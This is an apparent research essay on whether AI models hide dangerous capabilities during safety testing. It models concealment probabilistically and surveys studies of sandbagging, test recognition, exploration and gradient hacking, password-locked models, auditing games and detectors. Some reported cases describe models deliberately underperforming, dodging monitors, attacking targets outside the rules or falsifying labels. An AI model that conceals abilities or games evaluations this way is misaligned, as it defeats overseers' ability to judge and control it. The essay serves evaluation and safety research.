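The running example has a starting probability of 20% and a detection power of 0.9. If c is 0.3, a capable model gets a clean result with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.37. One clean result then lowers the probability of the capability to 8.5%, compared with 2.4% without concealment.

Out of 1,000 such models, 200 have the capability and 60 of those conceal it. The test catches 126 of the other 140. A second test of the same kind would catch most of the remaining 14, and a few more would catch nearly all of them. But the 60 concealing models pass every time, along with the 800 incapable ones. The concealing models make up 7.0% of these 860, so, as with a loose proxy, no number of further tests of this kind can bring the probability that a passing model has the capability below 7.0%.

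| Probability that a capable model conceals | Capability after one clean result | Lowest level that repeated tests can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4% | 0% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 0.25% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| 30% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

When c is 0.3, raising the test's detection power from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the probability that the model has the capability after one clean result only from 8.5% to 7.1%. Reducing c to 0.1 while keeping the detection power at 0.9 would lower it to 4.5%.

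The floor exists only if the concealment is consistent. Suppose a capable model had a 30% chance of concealing on each test, independently of the others. It would pass one test with probability 0.37 but all three with probability 0.05, and three clean results would lower the probability of the capability to about 1.3%. The value of c depends on how a model behaves across all its tests, so evaluators can't infer it from the share of individual answers that the model fakes.

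### One policy behind every answer

A developer might hope to get below the floor by combining different kinds of test, such as a benchmark, a red-teaming campaign and a trial with human users. If the three tests were independent and a clean result on each had a likelihood ratio of 0.1, the combined ratio for three clean results would be 0.001.

Kaur explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* why this multiplication can fail. She considers a model that infers it is being tested and adopts a single strategic policy for all its answers. Whether the model is dangerous affects which policy it adopts, and the policy determines what evaluators observe. By the data processing inequality, processing a signal can't add information about its source, so all the tests together can't reveal more about whether the model is dangerous than the policy itself would.

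Suppose evaluators could see a model's policy for answering tests and learned that it answers exactly as an incapable model would. An incapable model always does this, and a capable one does it with probability c, so the likelihood ratio of capable to incapable would be c. Evaluators who see only clean results have no stronger evidence than this, so their ratio can't be lower than c. If c is 0.3, clean results from three kinds of test have a combined ratio of at least 0.3, however different the tests look.

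Kaur says that this argument does not by itself prove how tight the limit is. It also covers only evidence that depends on the model's choices. Records of what the developer trained the model on, or measurements inside the network, could lower the probability further.

Concealment can also mislead evaluators about how good their test is. If they measure detection power on a reference model that doesn't conceal, they may find a power of 0.9 when the power against the model they care about is 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63. They would then report a 2.4% chance of danger after one clean result when the correct figure was 8.5%, and the ratio between the correct and reported figures would grow with every further clean result.

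### Deception in a telepathy experiment

Researchers who study people have faced a similar problem. The physicist E. T. Jaynes analysed one case in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook on probability. Gloria Stewart reportedly guessed 9,410 of 37,100 cards correctly, when chance would give about 7,420. Her score was 25.8 standard deviations above chance. If chance and telepathy were the only possible explanations, telepathy would be nearly certain.

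Jaynes pointed out that deception could explain the figures just as well. He used the word broadly, to include honest mistakes in record keeping, a hidden mirror, selective reporting and outright fraud. Let T be the prior probability of telepathy and D the combined prior of all the deceptions. Once the data have all but eliminated chance,

probability of telepathy ≈ T / (T + D)

Jaynes put his prior for telepathy at about 1 in 10 billion. If deception had a prior of 1 in 1,000, Stewart's score would shift probability from chance almost entirely to deception. The probability of telepathy would rise only to about 1 in 10 million, and more scores of the same kind would not raise it further.

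Concealment limits how strongly a clean result can support incapability, just as deception limits how strongly the card results can support telepathy. But Stewart's result was suspect because it was so striking, whereas a clean result is unremarkable. The most likely hypothesis, that the model is incapable, predicts a clean result perfectly, so in the running example the probability that the model is capable and concealing rises only from 6% to 7%. Jaynes's analysis therefore doesn't support treating a clean result as a sign of deceit in itself. It would apply more closely if the result were odd, for instance if a model that excelled at every related task did much worse than its weaker predecessor on the dangerous one.

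Jaynes also describes overcoming such disbelief himself. When he and a colleague claimed that their method of analysing signals was orders of magnitude better than the usual one, other scientists at first thought it more likely that the two were charlatans. They gave away their software so that doubters could try it on their own data. This worked because it made deception less plausible, which more results from the same two people could not have done. Similarly, an evaluator who already has a long series of clean results needs evidence about c.

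### Prompted, trained and spontaneous sandbagging

Researchers have shown models sandbagging under three kinds of conditions, which have different implications for c. In prompted sandbagging, someone instructs the model to underperform. In trained sandbagging, someone fine-tunes it to underperform. In spontaneous sandbagging, the model underperforms without being instructed or trained to.

Van der Weij and colleagues published an early demonstration of prompted sandbagging in 2024. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with attempts to teach apes language, they told a model to give a wrong answer whenever a correct one might provide dangerous information. The model did so, but readily answered the same questions under control instructions. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) adds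 that the models in that study did worse on dangerous topics but kept their general performance. A high overall score therefore doesn't show that a model is trying on every part of a test.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a later experiment in which researchers asked models to hit target scores on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions tended to sandbag more readily. This shows what models can do on request, but it is a poor guide to what they would do unasked.

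OpenAI tested prompted concealment on its most capable public model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9% when told to sandbag on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. They missed roughly one in five of the questions they could have answered correctly, but still scored far above chance. A model can look knowledgeable and still get a clean result, as long as it scores below the evaluators' threshold.

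Developers can also train a model to sandbag. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team fine-tuned some models to underperform on evaluations under certain conditions and others to serve as decoys, then challenged a second team to tell them apart. The paper warns that bad actors could train a model this way to get it past dangerous-capability tests. A regulator who tests a company's model therefore has to include the company's honesty in c, even if the model has no aims of its own.

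In December 2024, Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, came closer to showing spontaneous underperformance. As *Lessons from a Chimp* describes the experiment, a model had the goal of advancing mathematical research and learned that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. It did worse than it had without this information, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) classes Apollo's findings as spontaneous scheming, but *Lessons from a Chimp* calls the information a secondary instruction, which makes the case look more like prompting. Nobody told the model to fail, but the researchers supplied both the goal and the reason for failing, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would arrive at such a reason on its own.

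### How often models recognise a test

A model that conceals only during tests has to recognise when it is being tested, and models increasingly do. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. When Apollo tested Astra a year later, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum effort. GPT-5.5 had done so in 27.7% of samples at high effort.

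These tests were artificial, which may have made them easy to recognise. OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 real coding tasks from its own staff, with simulated tool responses. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these replays and Sol's in 2.8%. In the original traffic, which came from several models, the rate was 0.76%. Anthropic's models don't show such a clear trend. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that Anthropic found this model mentioned being evaluated more often than its recent predecessors, although one set of Anthropic's measurements showed the opposite.

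None of these percentages is an estimate of c, because they leave out models that recognise a test without writing that down and include models that recognise a test but try their best anyway. Consistency also matters, because a model that recognised each of ten independent tests with a probability of 41.1% would recognise all ten only about once in 7,000 attempts.

A cautious model could avoid that difficulty by underperforming whenever it couldn't rule out a test. But it would then also withhold the ability from many real users, so it would be less useful to attackers than its hidden ability suggests. It could still be dangerous if it waited until it was sure nobody was testing it.

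### Tests that a model could fail on purpose

Developers could argue that c is low because the model can't conceal anything. DeepMind's tests of stealth support this kind of argument. But a model that can conceal things could deliberately fail a test of that ability, and any test of whether it had done so would have the same weakness.

Suppose evaluators think there is a 60% chance that a model can't conceal its abilities, a 30% chance that it can but wouldn't, and a 10% chance that it can and would. They run a test that detects the ability to conceal 90% of the time if the model cooperates, and never if the model hides it. If the result is clean, the probabilities become 82%, 4% and 14%. The evaluators have almost ruled out that the model can conceal but wouldn't, but it is now more likely that it can and would, which is the case that worries them.

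In OpenAI's experiments, Sol showed no sandbagging on a software benchmark even when OpenAI told it to sandbag. Sol may have been unable to sandbag or may not have complied, and the scores alone don't show which.

A positive result is easier to interpret. Astra sandbagged when OpenAI told it to, and largely avoided detection when told to do that as well, which shows that it has the ability. The result is also some evidence that Astra does not hide its abilities as a general policy, since a model with that policy would probably have hidden this one. A model could still be open about sandbagging and hide something else.

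Evaluators can also mislead the model about which test matters. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a method that gives a model harmless questions, sometimes with a note presenting them as part of a dangerous-capability evaluation. A model that sandbags on such evaluations should do worse when the note is there. Evaluators don't have to measure any dangerous ability, because the model's score without the note serves as the baseline. The researchers instruct their model to underperform on dangerous-capability evaluations, so their experiment tests the method but can't show how often models sandbag without being told to. A model could defeat the comparison by noticing that the questions were harmless and answering them normally.

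Another reply is that some models are too weak to conceal their abilities well. *Option-Order Randomisation* reports that the small model Llama-3-8B, when told to sandbag, mostly chose particular positions in the list instead of identifying the right answers and avoiding them. Options E and F made up 58% of its answers. If skilled concealment develops out of crude attempts like this, developers should see clumsy cases before they face undetectable ones. This is a good reason to trust tests of weak models, but it is less convincing if capability jumps between versions or if developers train away only the clumsy attempts.

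Finally, developers can look for evidence that the model doesn't control. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic claims that the model was unable to undermine the company's assessment of its alignment. The supporting sections cover tests of sabotage ability, which a model could fail on purpose, and studies of the model's internal workings, which would be harder to fake. The report separately considers whether sandbagging could distort its assessment of the model's abilities. If researchers can interpret evidence from inside the model reliably, they could avoid relying on one fakeable test to check another.

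### The case that current models are not concealing

Most demonstrations of sandbagging involve a model that somebody instructed or trained to underperform. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company's findings about Astra evading monitors come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade them. The UK AI Security Institute looked for unprompted sabotage of safety research by Astra and found none. That evidence is related, but *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) rightly distinguishes a model that holds back on safety work from one that hides a dangerous capability in order to escape restrictions.

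Models have also displayed dangerous capabilities when doing so led to restrictions. Because of Astra's results in hacking tests, OpenAI classified it as Critical, limited access to it and monitored it more closely. If Astra had been trying to avoid such measures, it should have done worse on the tests.

In simulated hacking challenges where the rules did not mention internet access, the UK institute found that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. A model determined to look harmless would have behaved well whenever it suspected a test, and so would have avoided these attacks.

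To succeed, concealment would also have to hold across the many versions of a model that developers test, and in the reasoning they read. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's account of checking 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging or refusals. The transcripts came from the final model and partly trained versions, among others. Anthropic thought it unlikely that a model would sandbag and never write about it. If a model sandbagged in 100 of the transcripts and had an independent 5% chance of mentioning it in each, the probability of at least one admission would be 99.4%.

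Models get little practice at failing on purpose during training, because developers mostly reward correct answers and completed tasks. A model that generally underperformed would earn less reward. To sandbag spontaneously, a model would have to do its best in training and underperform only in the tests that matter, in pursuit of some later gain.

### The case that they might be

If evaluators are bad at catching sandbagging, the lack of known spontaneous cases is weak evidence that there are none. OpenAI told Astra to sandbag and hide it, then had a monitoring system read its reasoning. On the test of dangerous knowledge, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of Astra's sandbagged answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. It caught none of Astra's on the software benchmark. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

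Concealment weakens Anthropic's argument from written reasoning in the same way. If a model mentioned its sandbagging in only 0.1% of cases instead of 5%, the chance of finding at least one admission in those 1,000 transcripts would fall from 99.4% to under 10%. Mowshowitz doubts that models will keep admitting to sandbagging, and expects the admissions to stop when the danger is greatest.

Astra displayed its capabilities, but this evidence is subject to a selection effect. Developers know which models revealed dangerous capabilities, but their records would list a model that successfully hid one as incapable. They therefore can't use a count of the models that revealed such capabilities to estimate the proportion of capable models that hide them.

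The skills that concealment requires are also improving quickly. OpenAI gave models instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In passages of roughly 1,000 tokens (word fragments), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. The UK institute estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol, though prior exposure to the problems may have inflated the result. OpenAI found that Astra can't hide long reasoning inside innocent-looking text, which it considers somewhat reassuring, but a model can deliberately choose a wrong multiple-choice answer without much reasoning.

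There are signs of unprompted evasion too. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy target, and in some runs mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning. In those runs Astra wrote far less reasoning, and in some successful attacks none at all, although OpenAI had not asked it to evade the monitor. Mentioning a monitor didn't make Astra's sandbagging harder to catch on the test of dangerous knowledge, so the effect wasn't general. In a separate simulation of a research task by Apollo, Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra in only 17 of 10,000. But Apollo warned that low rates like this are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra recognised tests so often and Apollo had only three days with it.

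*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI's results are consistent with training that suppressed particular misbehaviours without correcting their cause. The system card reports minor flags on 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol, which doesn't support the post's claim that minor misbehaviour was almost exactly as common in both. Serious flags fell further, by 53%. Suppression could produce this pattern, but so could a real improvement in alignment.

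Theory suggests that a sufficiently strategic model would sandbag. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that takes 50 tests and earns points for dangerous behaviour. If its total reaches a threshold, the evaluators shut it down. Otherwise they release it, and it can keep earning points without supervision. Its most dangerous action earns 78.4 points on average and its least dangerous 2.4. If the threshold is 200, three of the most dangerous actions would typically get it shut down, so its best strategy relies heavily on the least dangerous one. The longer it expects to operate after release, the more it gains by holding back during the tests.

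The result depends on an agent that wants to act dangerously, understands the threshold and plans beyond its release. Dyer and colleagues suggest that advanced models might reason this way if they had some drive to survive. Their mathematics can't show whether any current model has such a drive.

### What value c deserves

On balance, the evidence about current models fits a value of a few percent better than the 30% in the example. Spontaneous concealment would have to be consistent across many tests and versions, and the most capable public model has openly displayed skills that led to restrictions. But this is a judgement based on incomplete evidence, and the relevant skills are improving rapidly, which is a reason to raise the estimate for each new model.

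The value of c should also be higher than the average for all models, because it is the probability of concealment given that the model has the dangerous capability. A model able to plan a sophisticated attack is probably better than most at recognising tests and controlling its answers.

The stakes determine whether a few percent is low enough. With L as the loss ratio between releasing a dangerous model and delaying an acceptable one, and a starting probability of 20%, repeated clean results can justify a release only if

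c ≤ 4 / L

If L is 20, c can be as high as 20%, and the possibility of concealment alone wouldn't prevent a release. If L is 100, the limit is 4%, and people can reasonably disagree about whether current models meet it. If L is 1,000, as it might be for an engineered pandemic, c has to be 0.4% or less, and no evidence so far justifies such a precise assurance.

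## Whether concealment can be detected or trained away

Developers who suspect that a model is hiding a capability can search for signs of concealment. They can also train the model on the dangerous task and see whether the capability appears. Both methods are meant to lower c, the probability that a model with the capability hides it throughout testing. This probability limits what clean results can establish, however many there are.

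A search that finds no concealment is another clean result, so its value depends on how likely it was to catch a model that conceals. Let m be the probability that the search misses such a model, and f the probability that it raises a false alarm about a model that conceals nothing. When a model passes both the search and a long series of capability tests, the limit changes from c to

c × m / (1 − f)

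Suppose c is 5%, and a search catches half of the models that conceal and never raises false alarms. The limit falls to 2.5%. For a harm 1,000 times as bad as a delay, the limit has to be 0.4% or less, so the search would have to catch at least 92% of concealing models. A search that clears concealing models as often as honest ones does not change the limit. The formula also covers training if m is the probability that training fails to bring out a hidden capability and f is the probability that it makes an incapable model look capable.

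### What each kind of evaluation assumes

Most evaluations give a model tasks without first training it on them. In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Hubinger argues that evaluators can trust these tests only if the model isn't gaming them, because nothing penalises a wrong answer. He doubts that more realistic tests would help, because a cautious model could keep gaming them until it saw something evaluators couldn't fake, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factorise.

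Reinforcement learning makes it harder for a model to hide a capability. The model attempts the dangerous task many times in a contained setting, and training reinforces whatever it did when it succeeded. Holding back earns less reward, so training should remove that behavior. But if the model holds back by never trying the approach that would work, training has no success to reward, and the model looks as incapable afterward as it did before. Researchers call this exploration hacking.

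Supervised training avoids that problem because evaluators supply the correct answers. They might collect several hundred questions, divide them at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other. To keep a capability hidden, the model would have to interfere with how training changes it, which researchers call gradient hacking. It might arrange to fail badly whenever training altered its goals, so that training would avoid altering them. Hubinger thinks gradient hacking is so difficult that evaluators can probably trust supervised training until models are well beyond human ability. He makes an exception for models that can edit their own weights or store commitments in a database.

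Evaluators still need reinforcement learning for tasks they can grade but can't demonstrate. Hubinger suggests starting with supervised training on weak demonstrations, then using reinforcement learning to build on them. A model that can't tell which tasks humans can demonstrate won't know when it is safe to hold back.

None of this training measures propensity. Hubinger hoped that researchers would learn to measure it by examining a model's internal workings, but he did not state the assumption behind such evaluations and wrote "???" in its place.

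Exploration hacking has been demonstrated experimentally. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained models to underperform selectively, then tried to bring out the hidden skills with reinforcement learning. The models resisted on biosecurity and AI research tasks while performing normally on related ones. Current frontier models, given enough information about their training, sometimes reasoned explicitly about holding back, and did so more often when they had picked up that information indirectly from their environment. Their reasoning doesn't show that they could carry out the strategy, and the models that did carry it out had been trained to do so by the researchers. The results show that m isn't zero for reinforcement learning, but not how large it is.

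### More ordinary ways for training to fail

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that supervised training is more likely to fail for mundane reasons, such as a shortage of examples, than because of gradient hacking. A developer with ten dangerous tasks might train a model on five and test it on the other five. If the model sandbags only on collusion with other models, there is an even chance that this task is in the test half. In that case, training doesn't correct the sandbagging, and the model's failure on the test looks like a real lack of ability.

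People also may not be able to demonstrate what the model does best. AI agents often succeed by methods that no person would use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts. Training such an agent to imitate a person could lower its performance, and the developer would then underestimate what the agent can do, even if it was not concealing any ability.

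A model might also be able to distinguish its own text from text written by others. It could then copy the demonstrations faithfully during training and go back to sandbagging when it produced its own answers. Redwood Research suggests splicing human passages into the model's writing at irregular points, so that the model can't predict which words it has to imitate. Training may also fail to remove rare sandbagging, because underperforming on one task in a thousand barely affects a model's training score.

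There is also a good argument that training will usually remove sandbagging. A sandbagging model follows a fairly simple rule, and developers can remove simple rules with few examples, as they do when they train a model to stop refusing. A model that underperforms on many tasks also has to withstand everything its developers do to make it more useful, while if it underperforms on only a few, those scores stand out from the rest. Such low scores are harder to notice for unfamiliar abilities, because nobody knows how well the model should do on them.

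In early 2025, Redwood Research relied partly on the belief that models could barely do the reasoning that sandbagging requires. That belief is now less well supported, because OpenAI's Sol and Astra have both lowered their scores when asked.

### Unlocking models that hide a skill

Researchers can check these arguments by building models that hide a known ability and trying to recover it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to do their best when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In the programming experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

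Researchers could easily recover skills they had locked behind a password by training the model on good examples. On tasks that required long answers, such as writing a program, a single correct solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 solutions worked little better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because the model learns less from a single letter than from a whole solution. Training on one skill could even unlock others locked with different passwords.

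Poor examples were much less effective. When the examples came from an older, weaker model, the locked models outperformed that model but stayed below their own best performance, however many examples they saw. Reinforcement learning could recover most of the remaining performance if the starting examples were good enough and the researchers could recognise a good answer.

These results suggest that, for capabilities evaluators can demonstrate, m is small and training could reduce c to a fraction of its original value. The results are less encouraging for the most worrying capabilities, because evaluators often have no correct answers to train on.

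### A game of hidden sandbaggers

Researchers can recover a hidden skill more easily when they know which model is hiding it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports a contest in which a blue team had to work out which of a red team's five models were sandbagging and on which tasks.

The red team made two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, by training a large open model to imitate a smaller one unless it received a password. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task and Oak only on hacking challenges. To prove that the ability remained, each had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task with the password than without it. The other three models were decoys. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was a small model padded to look like a larger one.

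In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It also had an honest copy of the small model for comparison. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct demonstrations. A verdict was correct if the team gave a sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging, or a decoy no more than 50%.

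| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Decoy with double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Decoy that switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Decoy padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. It probably exaggerated its confidence because the rules rewarded extreme figures, but its mistakes were real. At the end of the first phase, it was confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy.

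In the first phase, the blue team cleared one of the two sandbaggers and none of the three honest decoys. In the second phase, it cleared one sandbagger and one decoy. It therefore cleared sandbaggers at least as often as honest models. Five models are far too few to estimate the formula's m or f, but an audit with this record gives no reason to lower c.

### Which methods found them

Reading transcripts was the least reliable method. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of the smaller model it imitated, and the team found nothing suspicious in them. An automated reviewer flagged Baobab's 49.9% score on a science test because a score so close to half might be deliberate. The team also distrusted Yew, a padded copy of the team's own trusted comparison model, because it seemed too weak for its apparent size. Evaluators who expect a model to be powerful can easily mistake a real lack of ability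 for deliberate underperformance.

Transcripts had been more useful in a practice round with two cruder sandbaggers. The team caught one of them from its transcripts and raised no false alarms. Those models sometimes made obviously intentional mistakes. Anthropic's check of 1,000 transcripts for signs of sandbagging is therefore better evidence against clumsy sandbagging, or sandbagging by a model that reasons openly, than against sandbagging by a model like Cedar.

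Changing the prompt helped little, because honest models also performed better with some prompts, including ones unrelated to the task. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, worked better. The blue team trained probes to tell honest statements from dishonest ones, and the readings for Cedar were clearly raised on many tests. But double negatives also raised the readings, and the probes failed on Oak. The team didn't trust the probes enough to act on the Cedar readings.

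Training exposed Cedar. After the team trained it on one correct demonstration, its scores rose sharply, and the improvement carried over to other tasks. Training on a single science question raised its score on the hacking challenges by 17 percentage points. Oak's scores on the hacking challenges did not improve after training on other tasks, so the team became less suspicious of Oak, the one sandbagger it had caught. The team ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking challenges themselves. When the researchers did this after the game, one demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

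The model that sandbagged widely was easy to train out of it, which fits half of Redwood Research's dilemma. The evidence fits the other half less well, because although Oak's narrow failure drew some attention, the team couldn't rule out that an honest model would have failed in the same way.

Even training raised false alarms. Training on one demonstration raised Baobab's science test score by 10 points, and most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe because they could repeat the winning moves they had seen. Oak gained 35 points, far more than the 13 the password restored, so training had evidently taught it something as well as uncovering what it hid.

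This sort of error matters less for a release decision, because a developer only needs to know how dangerous a model is once training has removed any sandbagging, and an overestimate is on the safe side. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* recommends that developers train models on the evaluation tasks to bring out any hidden ability, without waiting until they can detect it. Training on the task itself fully restored both sandbaggers' performance, which is the strongest evidence so far that developers can make m small. But they would have to train on every dangerous task, because training a model like Oak on one task doesn't reveal its ability on the others. They would also still want to know whether a model had been sandbagging, because that would be a reason to distrust everything else it did.

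### Looking for sandbagging in the scores

Evaluators without access to a model's weights have to rely on its answers. Dyer and colleagues propose a statistical test for an imaginary agent that earns points for dangerous behaviour and is shut down if it earns too many. The test compares how probable the agent's scores would be under the best sandbagging strategy and under honest incompetence, which they model as always taking the least dangerous action. It presumes that the agent is sandbagging, so evaluators need evidence against that to conclude that the agent is harmless.

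Researchers simulated 10,000 runs each for sandbagging and incompetent agents at each setting, with 50 tests per run. When the agent could earn up to 500 points before shutdown, the test almost perfectly separated the two kinds. With a limit of 100 points, it was almost useless if the agent expected even 100 unsupervised actions after release. The strict limit forces a sandbagger to behave almost exactly like an agent that can't do anything dangerous.

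In this test, strict thresholds hide the evidence of concealment, even though they are meant to make testing safer. Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping the agent from learning how strict the threshold is. That conflicts with the demand that developers publish their thresholds so outsiders can check their decisions. A developer could publish them after testing, but later models might then learn them from their training data. The test also requires evaluators to know what the best sandbagging strategy looks like, and the researchers acknowledge that an advanced agent might anticipate the test and sandbag differently.

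*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies two checks to real language models that researchers had told to underperform. One flags a model whose pattern of right and wrong answers doesn't fit its overall ability, such as one that fails easy questions but passes hard ones. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, this check caught 90% of runs in which the model underperformed on selected topics and 97% of runs in which a trigger caused it to underperform. But it caught only 35% of runs in which the model lowered its performance evenly, because the model's answers then resembled those of a weaker honest model.

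The other check compares a model's ability on 40 questions with its past record. It caught 84% of the runs in which the model sandbagged evenly, and the two checks together caught between 94% and 97% of all sandbagging runs. If the two checks miss 5% of concealing models and wrongly flag 10% of the others, and c starts at 5%, the limit falls to about 0.28%. That is low enough even for a harm 1,000 times as bad as a delay.

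A flag would be much weaker evidence than an all-clear. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 200 have the dangerous capability, and if c is 5%, ten of those conceal it. The checks would flag nine or ten of these ten, along with 99 of the other 990 models, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct. Evaluators could use a flag as a reason to investigate further, but not as proof of concealment.

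The favourable figure for an all-clear assumes that the model's past scores were honest. If a model had hidden an ability since first acquiring it, there would be no higher earlier score to compare against, so the second check, which is the one that catches uniform sandbagging, would miss it. The models were also following instructions, and a model that chose its own way to underperform might not leave the same patterns.

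### Making the model believe the test

*Propensities Please* compares harmless questions with and without a note about dangerous capabilities. The comparison works only if the model believes the note. The model in the experiment, Kimi K2.6, sandbagged as instructed on only 43% of the questions with the note. When it didn't sandbag, it was often because it doubted the note.

The researchers then trained the model on invented documents that presented the note's claims as established facts. Afterwards it sandbagged on 96% of the questions with the note and, as before the training, on none of the questions without it. The same technique exposed other concealed behaviour. In one test, a sales assistant instructed to pursue sales above all else hid unfavourable terms from a customer in 11% of cases when told in a message that nobody was monitoring it. After training on documents that supported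 the message, it did so in 90%.

The training wasn't really necessary for Kimi, because the difference between 43% with the note and zero without it would already have been unmistakable over a hundred or so questions. The technique would matter more for a model that almost always responded as if it were being tricked.

Training could also create misbehaviour instead of revealing it, so the researchers ran controls. An ordinary model that they had no reason to suspect showed no change in the sales test, and training on unrelated documents produced no significant increase in misbehaviour. These controls suggest f is low, although one ordinary model isn't enough to measure it. The researchers are more cautious about m, saying that a model that shows no change may still have something to hide, because it may not have believed the documents or may have had too little incentive to misbehave.

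Before building their test models, the researchers looked for existing models that would hide their aims without being told to. They put 13 open-weight models in staged situations where misbehaviour would help the model or its developer avoid some threat. None showed signs of behaving well merely because someone was watching. This is only weak evidence for a low c, because even if 20% of such models concealed their aims, there would be about a 5% chance of finding none among 13. The survey also depended on reading the models' reasoning, and it didn't test whether the models would hide a dangerous ability.

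### From built sandbaggers to unaided ones

In nearly all these experiments, researchers had trained or instructed the model to conceal its capabilities. A model that learned to do this unaided might be easier to catch. Cedar and Oak had been trained to sandbag out of habit, so they didn't need to reason about it. An unaided model would have to work out when to underperform and by how much, and might do some of this in its written reasoning. It might also represent its own behavior as deception, which could make its internal activity easier to interpret.

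A model that sandbags for a reason might be harder to catch than Cedar and Oak, which had no such reason to resist training. It could adapt to attempts to train out the sandbagging by doing well on tasks it recognises as training and holding back elsewhere.

Methods already transfer poorly between different kinds of models built to sandbag. Adding random noise to a model's weights can disrupt sandbagging and raise its scores. The auditing game team had seen scores roughly double on models told to sandbag. With Cedar and Oak, the best score under noise averaged only 9% above normal on tasks where they sandbagged and 4% on tasks where they didn't. Training models to stop refusing harmful requests had restored hidden performance in earlier studies, but did not do so for these two. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026)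 likewise notes that probe performance varies between models and that probes generalise poorly across types of deception.

Researchers may also have built test models that give up their secrets too easily. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out that a method's success on such a model is little evidence of how it would do on a more capable one. The models in the study hid software flaws that a weaker overseer was likely to miss. After brief training on unrelated conversations, a password-locked model revealed 31% of these flaws, about as many as an ordinary model found after the same training. A newer model, built to resist such training, revealed 3%. It eventually stopped hiding the flaws, but only after eight times as much training.

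The same paper describes a promising method from another team, which used a weaker model to provide examples and then grade answers. The method recovered almost all the hidden performance of password-locked models and models instructed to sandbag, so it might help where humans can't demonstrate the task. But that team, too, had tested it only on models that weren't built to resist it.

Detectors face a similar problem. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) observes that researchers usually test a detector on one fixed sandbagger, but an attacker who learns which signal the detector uses can retrain the model to remove that signal. This risk matters most to a regulator who doesn't trust the company being inspected. An honest developer could accidentally produce the same result by training a model until a detector stopped flagging it.

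One can include this doubt in the estimate of c. Let t be the share of built sandbaggers that a method exposes, and h the probability that the method works equally well on unaided ones. If it doesn't, assume that it catches none of them. With no false alarms, the limit becomes

c × (1 − h × t)

If c is 5%, t is 0.95 and h is 0.7, the limit is about 1.7%. Raising t to 1, so that the method catches every model built to sandbag, would lower the limit only to 1.5%. To reach 0.4%, evaluators would have to be at least 92% sure that the method transfers, even if the method had never failed in an experiment.

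More experiments of the same kind won't make them that sure. Redwood Research suggests trying a method on a few models that underperform for very different reasons. Redwood argues that sandbagging is a simple rule that is easy to train away, which implies that the cause shouldn't matter much. If training worked on all of these models, that would support the argument and make a high value of h reasonable. The more resistant models built in 2026 count somewhat against the argument, although their builders designed them to withstand training.

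Redwood Research also identifies a limit that better test models can't remove. To find out whether a method recovers a hidden ability, researchers need to see the ability at least once, as Greenblatt and colleagues did with their password. They can't run that check for an ability that no model has ever shown, and a model might have an ability that no one knows how to bring out.
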